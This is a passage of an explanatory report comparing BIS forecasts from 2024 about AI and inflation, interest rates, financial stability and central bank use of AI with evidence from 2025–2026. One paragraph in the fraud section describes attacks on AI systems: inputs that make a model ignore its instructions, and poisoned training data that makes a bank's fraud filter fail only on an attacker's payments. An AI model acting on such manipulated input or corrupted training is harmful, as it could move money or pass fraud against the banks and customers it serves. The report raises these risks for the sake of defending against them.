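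Two other shocks affected prices in the same period. One was US tariffs, whose average rate settled at 10% in the second half of 2025 after announced rates had peaked above 25%. The BIS cites estimates that the US firms most affected by tariffs absorbed about two thirds of the extra cost and passed the rest on to consumers. As a rough illustration, if imported goods are a tenth of what households buy and tariffs add 7.5% to their cost, passing on a third of the increase would raise the price level by 0.25%. Prices would rise further if firms later restored their profit margins.

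The oil shock was larger. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026 removed about 13% of the world's normal crude supply, and Brent crude rose 67% to a brief peak of $120 a barrel. By the BIS annual report in June, global inflation had risen half a percentage point since the conflict began. Excluding food and energy from inflation removes the direct effect of higher petrol prices, but not the effect of more expensive plastics and freight on other prices. Panetta (2026), in *The economic and financial system amidst uncertainty and innovation*, described the energy shock and AI as opposing forces on the world economy, though both can raise prices.

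Comparing countries provides only limited evidence on whether the AI boom raised inflation. Before the oil shock, inflation in most countries was at its target or on the way there. The United States was a notable exception, but it had both the AI boom and the tariffs. Australia looks like a better test, since data centre investment exceeded 1% of GDP there and the country hadn't raised tariffs as the United States had. Its central bank did raise interest rates because of domestic inflation, but so did Colombia's, and data centres aren't blamed for inflation there.

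For the same reason, the published inflation rate alone is not enough to refute the view that AI is disinflationary. AI may already have been lowering costs, in which case inflation would have been even higher without it.

### One estimate of AI's contribution

Abo-Zaid (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation*, tried to separate AI from the other causes statistically. He built a quarterly US index from four components: investment in information-processing equipment, software and research; the services of the accumulated capital; data centre construction; and AI patents. He put them on a common scale, averaged them, and estimated

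*π*ₜ = *α* + *β*Δ*Z*ₜ + *θ*′*X*ₜ + *ε*ₜ

where *π*ₜ is inflation in the prices of domestically produced goods and services, Δ*Z*ₜ is the change in the AI index during the quarter, and *X*ₜ contains other influences, among them energy prices, supply bottlenecks, tariffs and government transfers to households. AI's contribution in a quarter is *β* times the change in the index. On average it came to 0.16 percentage points a year with these controls and 0.20 without most of them.

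Abo-Zaid warns that these are associations, not causal effects. The results also depend heavily on the index. Leaving out data centres reduces the contribution to between 0.03 and 0.06 points. Using only capital services raises it to more than one point, and in one alternative method to 3.5 points, which is more than the Fed's inflation target. Using only patents reduces it to roughly zero. Most software and research spending in 2014, when the series with data centres begins, had little to do with AI, so the index partly tracks the growth of the whole technology sector.

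Abo-Zaid's 90% range for the estimate with controls, 0.10 to 0.23, also leaves out the uncertainty about *β*, because he calculated it from how much the estimated contribution varies between quarters. Since the index usually rises, a range calculated this way would exclude zero even if *β* were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 0.2 is best read as a plausible size for the effect.

Evidence from individual industries is mixed. Abo-Zaid found that US industries with more exposure to AI had producer-price inflation about 0.75 to 1 percentage point higher after 2022. A European study by Borowski and colleagues, which he cites, linked higher AI adoption to lower producer-price inflation. The results could both be right, because an industry's exposure to AI is different from its adoption of AI.

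### Does AI justify lower interest rates?

Before he became chair of the Federal Reserve, Kevin Warsh argued that AI could be a powerful disinflationary force (Schmedders, 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). If AI lets the economy grow faster without adding to inflation, the Fed can set lower interest rates. In *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, Levin (2026) called this a long-run bet, made while AI was clearly adding to inflation.

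Warsh has since become more guarded. In October 2026 he warned of an AI "shock" and pledged to contain inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). In a speech on 16 November he said AI could speed up the generation of ideas and keep growth well above its long-run average, but he also discussed job losses and a possible fall in share prices. He didn't mention inflation. Many of Warsh's colleagues blame data centre construction for faster price rises, Rugaber reported, and many had signalled support for further rate increases.

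In a speech in September, Panetta argued that investment in computing, energy and specialised labour was already raising demand and could raise inflation until supply expanded. Nordqvist (2026), in *Bank of Italy says the way AI gains are shared could affect inflation*, reports that Panetta also linked the effect on inflation to who receives the gains. Workers who expect higher pay may spend early, while those who fear for their jobs may save, which would make the disinflationary effect appear sooner. This is a better account of anticipation than the one in the BIS model, where people who foresee AI always expect a higher income.

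The two sides disagree more about what to do now than about the long run. Aldasoro and colleagues warned that a central bank will keep rates too low if it overestimates the gains in supply, and will hold back the economy unnecessarily if it underestimates them. They recommended moving gradually and following the data.

On present evidence the demand side has the stronger case, since the investment is already measurable and the productivity gain is still hard to find in national figures. The argument for lower rates could also fail even if AI succeeds completely, because faster productivity growth makes investment more profitable, so firms want to borrow more and the natural rate rises. In the BIS model the policy rate falls at first but ends up higher than it began.

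### The BIS scenarios of 2026

In 2026 the BIS looked further ahead, with a model in which AI can take over a growing share of tasks and in which workers and owners of capital are separate groups. It produced four scenarios:

| Scenario | Output growth | Natural rate of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at about 2% a year | Unchanged |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a fixed amount | Rises |
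| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Rises |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below its old trend | Rises, then falls below its old level |

Even the bounded boost would be extraordinary, because trend growth has had no such permanent shift since the Industrial Revolution. In the transformative scenario, AI improves itself and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), an October working paper, develops the newest of the four ideas, the demand bottleneck. Automation moves income from wages, which people mostly spend, to further investment in AI, so the consumer market shrinks relative to what the economy can produce. Firms that foresee this find it unprofitable to automate the next task, and innovation stalls for lack of customers, even though the technology would allow more. Inflation then falls. This argument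 greatly extends the 2024 chapter's point that displaced workers spend less.

How likely this is depends on how much the profits from innovation rely on consumer spending, which the BIS lists as unknown. Governments could also weaken the mechanism by taxing the owners of capital and supporting household incomes. The record-low labour share in the United States is equally consistent with the bottleneck and the transformative scenario. The high investment and rising demand seen so far would be expected early in any scenario except business as usual.

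### Price-setting by algorithm and public debt

In 2024 the BIS also expected AI to change how firms set prices. Large online retailers already used algorithms that changed prices more often and kept them more uniform across locations. If smaller firms did the same, changes in fuel prices or exchange rates would affect consumer prices faster.

The later research that Abo-Zaid reviews is mostly about a related question, the size of profit margins. Adams and colleagues (2025) found that margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing tools. Wider margins could raise prices without making them respond faster to shocks. The 2025 tariffs were a large test of how fast prices respond, and the most affected US firms passed on only a third of the cost. They may have held back because they didn't know which tariffs would last, so the episode doesn't refute the BIS, but it shows that managers can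 be unwilling to change prices even when software can do it in seconds.

The BIS was cautious about AI's effect on public debt. It said faster growth would reduce the debt burden, but higher interest rates and support for displaced workers could use up much of the gain. It also thought AI was unlikely to cover the costs of ageing populations and the green transition. For a government with debt equal to 100% of GDP, an extra half a percentage point of growth lowers the debt ratio by about 0.5% of GDP a year, but an equal rise in the average interest rate on the debt cancels that benefit.

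Since then the finances of rich countries have worsened. Their budget deficits, before interest payments and adjusted for the business cycle, have averaged 1.9% of GDP since 2022, up from 1.1% over the previous two decades. Government bond yields have also risen above growth rates in many countries. The BIS attributes this to wars, the pandemic, energy costs and a failure to save in good years, so it isn't evidence about AI's effects. But in the illustration above, the whole benefit of AI would cover only about a quarter of a deficit of 1.9% of GDP.

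## Finance and central banks: expected uses and risks against the record

The BIS ranked finance as the industry most exposed to AI because so much of its work is cognitive and relies on data. Loan officers, claims handlers and fund managers spend much of their time reading documents and judging risks, and models can learn from records of their past decisions.

### What the BIS expected AI to do in finance

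In payments, the BIS hoped AI could reverse the decline of correspondent banking. A bank with no direct link to a bank abroad sends money through a third bank, the correspondent, which must check that the money isn't linked to crime. The correspondent earns little on each payment and risks a large fine if it misses a criminal one, so many banks have given up the business and some regions are now poorly connected. If AI made the checks cheaper and more reliable, serving those regions could become profitable again.

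In lending, the BIS expected AI to find "invisible primes", sound borrowers whom credit scores miss. For example, a tenant who has never borrowed may have a poor score or none, even after paying rent and phone bills on time for ten years. A model that uses bank transaction data can detect those payments. But the BIS also cited evidence from the US mortgage market that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to get lower interest rates when credit scores came from machine learning.

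Insurers can use AI to estimate damage from photographs of a flooded house and check whether the claim matches. AI's ability to draw such inferences could also let insurers guess characteristics that the law forbids them to use. Asset managers can represent shares as points in space, much as language models represent words, so that companies with similar hidden features are close together. The BIS warned that this could become a zero-sum race, since a fund that spots a cheap share first makes much of its profit at the expense of slower traders.

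Financial firms have adopted AI, though estimates of how many depend on who is surveyed and how AI is defined. The BIS cited surveys in which around 70% of financial firms used it for tasks such as fraud detection and credit scoring. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the share at 75%, up from 58% in 2022. Only 17% of the uses involved foundation models, the large general models that include LLMs, so most uses relied on older kinds of AI. UK regulators repeated the survey in 2026, so the 2024 figures are best treated as a baseline.

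The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* gives a much lower figure for early 2025, when 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, compared with 16% across the economy. The finance and real estate group includes estate agents and many small firms, and large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI. At the high end, Central Banking's *Over 90% of Japan's financial institutions use GenAI* (2026) describes a Bank of Japan survey in which most respondents called the technology usable but in need of improvement in all areas.

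None of these surveys tests the benefits the BIS described. That would require data on whether correspondent banks have returned to the regions they left, or on how often borrowers repay loans that AI approved despite their credit scores.

### Fraud, cyber attacks and manipulated models

In 2024 the BIS warned that generative AI could help criminals write convincing messages, imitate voices and produce malicious software. The cost of each message matters as much as its quality. If a successful scam brings in £500 and each personalised message costs £5 to prepare, the scam makes a profit only when more than one recipient in 100 falls for it. At 5p a message, it makes a profit when more than one in 10,000 does.

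By June 2026 the BIS stated as fact, rather than as a possibility, that the most advanced models "lower the cost and accelerate the pace of cyber attacks". A BIS study listed on Central Banking's *Artificial intelligence* page called for national and international cooperation against the new risks. Regulators' concern also grew after Anthropic introduced Mythos, according to The Star's *Global regulators trail banks in AI as Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026).

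The 2024 warning has held up well on capability, but the share of fraud losses due to AI is much harder to establish. Investigators can't tell from a well-written fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it, and losses can rise because more people bank online. To produce a credible estimate, they would need to record the use of AI case by case.

The BIS also described attacks on AI systems themselves. An attacker may give a model input that makes it ignore its instructions, or tamper with its training data. A bank with a corrupted fraud filter might see no change in the filter's average accuracy, because it fails only on the payments the attacker cares about. Banks also have reasons to keep such failures quiet, so the number of public cases would be a poor measure of how often they happen. The possible damage grows as firms move from chatbots to agents, which act without waiting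 for a person, because a manipulated agent with access to accounts could make a payment rather than just give a customer a wrong answer.

### Dependence on a few providers

The BIS expected a few companies to dominate the market for advanced models, because building one is very expensive and companies with more data can build better tools, which attract more users and therefore more data. A failure at one provider, or an attack on it, could then disrupt many banks at once.

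Many financial firms do rely on the same AI provider. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, is based on a survey from late 2025 and early 2026. According to The Star, 69% of all respondents and 76% of industry respondents relied on OpenAI. A bank may use several providers, so these figures don't show how many would have no alternative if OpenAI's service stopped.

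Financial firms may depend on a few suppliers even more for cloud services than for models. In the 2024 UK survey, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, the three most common providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. Two banks that choose different models may still run them in the same company's data centres.

Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* describes how regulators have responded, with European Union rules on technology suppliers and a UK regime that lets regulators directly oversee providers whose failure could affect many financial institutions. Financial Institutions News reports that the AI Consortium, which UK regulators set up with industry in May 2025, is working on concentration among model providers. These measures can reduce the harm from an outage without increasing the number of suppliers.

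### Herding

If many firms use similar algorithms trained on the same data, they may all sell at once and turn a small fall in prices into a large one. Some arithmetic shows how little similarity this takes. Suppose 100 funds each buy or sell an amount that varies by about £1 million from day to day. Their combined order, in millions of pounds, then typically varies by

√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of funds and *ρ* is the correlation between the orders of any two. If their decisions are unrelated, most trades cancel out and the result is £10 million. With a correlation of only 0.1 it is already £33 million, and if all the funds trade identically it is £100 million.

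To detect herding, a supervisor would need each firm's trades and would have to check whether firms with similar models traded alike more than the day's news explains. Measuring provider concentration can't replace this test, because using OpenAI to summarise contracts doesn't lead two banks to buy the same shares.

The clearest AI-related market fall in the 2026 BIS publications came in February, when shares in companies that sell software by subscription fell because AI threatened their business model. The bulletin by Aldasoro and colleagues describes investors reacting to news about AI. It does not attribute this fall, or any other, to similar trading algorithms, so it provides no evidence of AI-driven herding.

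The BIS also warned that algorithms might learn to collude without being told to. Its real-world evidence came from petrol stations, where pricing software is common. That evidence may not apply to financial markets with many more traders.

Central bankers still take the danger seriously. In a survey of ten central banks by the Official Monetary and Financial Institutions Forum, a think tank, the main worry was that AI-driven behaviour could "accelerate future crises", according to NDTV's *World's central banks are wary of AI, struggling to quit the dollar*. The banks that had gone furthest with AI were the most cautious. These are informed opinions about a future crisis, and they don't show that AI has caused herding so far.

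### The missing risk: share prices and debt

In 2024 the BIS was mainly concerned with how financial firms would use AI. Its table of stability risks covered the rest of the economy only as "spillovers from real sector", and it presented heavy investment in AI companies as a sign of rapid adoption. In *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), it listed the sustainability of the AI boom among the main pressure points in the world economy and warned that AI financing was increasingly leveraged.

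The largest operators of data centres, known as hyperscalers, used to fund their investment mostly from their own cash flow, but their spending has outgrown it and some now borrow. Aldasoro and colleagues put AI firms' bond issues at $243 billion in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from about 4% to 8%. AI firms also owed $200 billion in private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks), compared with almost nothing in 2016.

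Lenders often can't see who owes what to whom. If they could, an 8% share of the bond market would be manageable. In circular financing, a chip maker might buy a $10 billion stake in an AI company, which then spends the $10 billion on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses its investment and a large buyer. Hyperscalers also lease data centres from other companies on long contracts with exit clauses. If they use those clauses, the owners could be left with the debt and no tenant. The BIS noted that companies disclose the terms of such deals poorly and that borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once.

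The BIS used a model of a contest to explain why sensible companies would overspend. In the model, firms invest heavily because they expect only a few winners. In a simpler textbook version, five firms compete for a market worth 100, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. Each firm does best by spending 16, so together they spend 80 and keep a surplus of 20. If the market turns out to be worth only 50 after they have spent the money, they lose 30 in total, or 6 each. A firm that spent only 5 while the others spent 16 each would have lost about 1.4, but it would have earned about 2.2 instead of 4 if the market had been worth 100. A firm that expects success therefore has a reason to keep spending.

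Share prices add to the exposure. US companies make up about 64% of a widely used index of world shares. If AI firms account for 40% of that US portion, as they do of the US market, they make up roughly a quarter of the index, and a 30% fall in their prices alone would lower it by nearly 8%. American households hold more of their wealth in shares than they did in the dotcom years, so they would probably cut their spending by more than they did then.

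AI firms have strong earnings, which justify at least part of their high valuations. But lenders to the technology sector risk losses if AI disappoints, because AI firms may fail to repay, and also if it succeeds, because it may ruin software companies to which the same kinds of fund have lent heavily. By mid-2026 the cost of insuring some AI firms' debt had begun to rise, and some private credit funds had to sell assets because investors wanted their money back.

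Those are signs of strain but not yet a bust. Concern has kept growing since, as the headline of Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) shows. The ECB is the European Central Bank, and the FOMC is the committee that sets US interest rates. A day later, Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026) reported a similar warning from the ECB's Cornelia Holthausen. The risk of an AI bubble is the 2024 chapter's largest omission for anyone using it as a guide to AI and financial stability.

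### Project Aurora

The BIS also wanted central banks to use AI themselves. Its best example was Project Aurora, an experiment in detecting money laundering by the BIS Innovation Hub, its technology laboratory. Most countries rely on fixed rules, such as flagging every transfer above a certain amount. Criminals respond by splitting the money into small transfers through many accounts at different banks. Each bank sees a few payments that look ordinary, and the pattern is visible only across the whole network.

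Researchers created artificial payment data that included known cases of laundering. They trained several kinds of model on some of the cases and tested whether the models could find others. They did this with data from individual banks, from all banks in one country, and from banks across borders. Machine learning outperformed fixed rules, and pooling the data improved the results further. Graph neural networks, which learn from both accounts and the links between them, performed best.

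Fintech News Switzerland reports that the first phase, which ended in 2023, found up to three times as many complex schemes and cut false alarms by up to 80%. If a bank's rules flagged 1,000 payments, of which 50 were criminal, an 80% cut in false alarms would leave staff with 240 payments to check to find the same 50. About one alert in five would be right, instead of one in 20.

These results come from artificial data, in which the researchers knew every launderer. Real banks never learn about much of the laundering they handle, so they have fewer reliable cases for training, and real criminals change their methods once a new system starts to catch them. The BIS doubted that artificial data would help predict financial crises, because it reproduces only patterns people already understand. The same doubt applies to Aurora, though less strongly, since laundering is far more common than financial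 crises.

When the chapter appeared, Aurora was in its second phase. Two of the Hub's seven other AI projects were complete: Ellipse, which alerted supervisors to news about the firms they oversee, and Gaia, which extracted climate data from company reports. Gaia's language model was slow, sometimes produced false information, and could give different answers to the same question. The other five projects were still under way, including Raven, which processes documents on cyber security, and Spectrum, which sorts huge numbers of individual prices to help estimate inflation. All eight were experiments, and completing one doesn't mean any central bank uses the result in its daily work.

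### Nowcasting

Official GDP figures arrive weeks after a quarter has ended, but central banks have to set interest rates in the meantime. Nowcasting means estimating current conditions from data available sooner, such as card payments, job advertisements or electricity use. In the simplest version, an economist measures how these series moved with GDP in the past and uses those relationships to estimate current GDP from this month's readings.

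The BIS saw two ways for LLMs to help. First, they can turn text into numbers. In one example, a model picks out the sentences about supply chains in the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's summary of what businesses report, and rates each as positive or negative. The average rating gives an index of bottlenecks that can help predict inflation. Second, LLMs can forecast a series directly by treating a run of numbers like a sentence and predicting the next number, without a separate model for each task.

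The BIS cited work in which general models beat specialised ones, but tests on past data can overstate how well general models predict. Text from 2023 includes information about the inflation of 2022, so a model trained on it may "predict" that inflation partly by reproducing what was in the text. A fair test uses only the period after the training data end, which is short for a new model.

At least one expected use, text analysis, is now part of official work. The ECB used AI tools to study sentiment about financial stability for its *Financial Stability Review* of May 2026.

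### Who uses AI in central banks, and what holds them back

The 2024 chapter drew on two small surveys. In one, from January 2024, most of the 32 respondents from a group of central bank cyber experts expected generative AI to bring more benefits than risks for cyber security, above all by automating routine tasks. Each respondent accounts for about three percentage points of the result. The experts were also judging AI as a tool for defenders, well before the models that caused the alarm of 2026.

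In May 2024, 52 central banks answered questions about recruiting and keeping staff. Data scientists and AI specialists were in high demand, and public institutions often couldn't match private salaries. The results for each skill cover only central banks that had found recruitment or retention harder, so they overstate the problem for central banks as a whole. The survey doesn't show how central banks used AI.

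A larger IFC survey that autumn covered 60 jurisdictions (Naudon, 2026, *IFC survey on central banks' use of AI and ML*). The IFC is a BIS-hosted committee on central bank statistics. According to the BIS's *The use of artificial intelligence for policy purposes*, 33% of respondents were discussing internal use of AI extensively, 62% moderately and 5% not at all. Central banks were experimenting with generative AI for tasks such as finding information, according to the BIS (2025) summary of the results.

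In October 2026 the BIS published a successor, on how ready central banks are for AI. Cova (2026), in *AI readiness in central banks*, links their growing interest to AI's potential across a wide range of activities. Interest is easier to find than use in core work, however:

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| SEACEN's *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026) | Members of an Asian research and training centre for central banks | 95% apply AI to economic analysis and forecasting, 63% to supervision, 47% to payment systems |
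| Central Banking's *Economics Benchmarks 2026 report* (2026) | Economics departments of central banks | Average effect of AI on their work of three out of five, up from about two in 2023 and 2024 |
| NDTV's report on the think tank survey | Ten central banks | More than 60% say AI does not yet support core operations |

The SEACEN survey probably had only 19 respondents, since every published percentage is close to a multiple of one nineteenth. The 95% for forecasting probably includes some planned uses, because 11% of the institutions reported no current use of AI. The order of the uses still makes sense, because an economist can check a forecast before anyone acts on it, whereas an error in a payment system does immediate damage.

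In the SEACEN survey, 84% of respondents named risk management and cyber security as obstacles, and 79% named technical and data problems. SUERF's *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* adds the cost of secure computing and the difficulty of deciding whether to put confidential work on a commercial cloud. Central banks must also be able to explain their results, which is hard when a model can't reliably show how it reached them.

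Commercial banks seem to be adopting AI faster than their regulators. The Star reports the Cambridge finding that regulators trail the firms they oversee and would need their own AI agents to keep up. Authorities in emerging economies often lack the data and skills to use AI. Supervisors are catching up somewhat, as Central Banking reports a sharp rise in their use of it.

### Buy, build or share?

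A central bank can buy access to a commercial AI model or develop its own. Buying is cheaper at first and gives it access to models from the best-funded laboratories. But it learns less about how the model works, and it comes to depend on the same few companies whose importance to commercial banks worries it. Building a model gives it more control but requires computing power, well-organised data and specialists, whom it struggles to hire. It can also adapt an existing open model and run it in-house, which avoids the cost of training from scratch but still requires hardware and staff.

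The BIS proposed to ease this choice through a "community of practice", in which central banks would share knowledge, data and tools. They could buy commercial data together, publish their code, and pass on models already adapted to central bank language, so that a small central bank could use a model that a larger one had paid to develop. They could also work on models together without exchanging confidential data.

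The sharing of knowledge has largely happened. Central banks answer common surveys, the IFC has held workshops and published their contributions, and the BIS has described what the banks learned. Central Banking reports a meeting of 11 Asia-Pacific monetary authorities on AI risks, where Singapore and Thailand signed an agreement to fight fraud together.

Sharing data is harder, though it brought some of the largest gains in Aurora. Payment records are private, the laws that protect them differ between countries, and a central bank that shares them takes a legal risk while others get much of the benefit. Central banks can hold workshops without settling these issues first, which helps explain why cooperation has gone furthest in activities of that kind.
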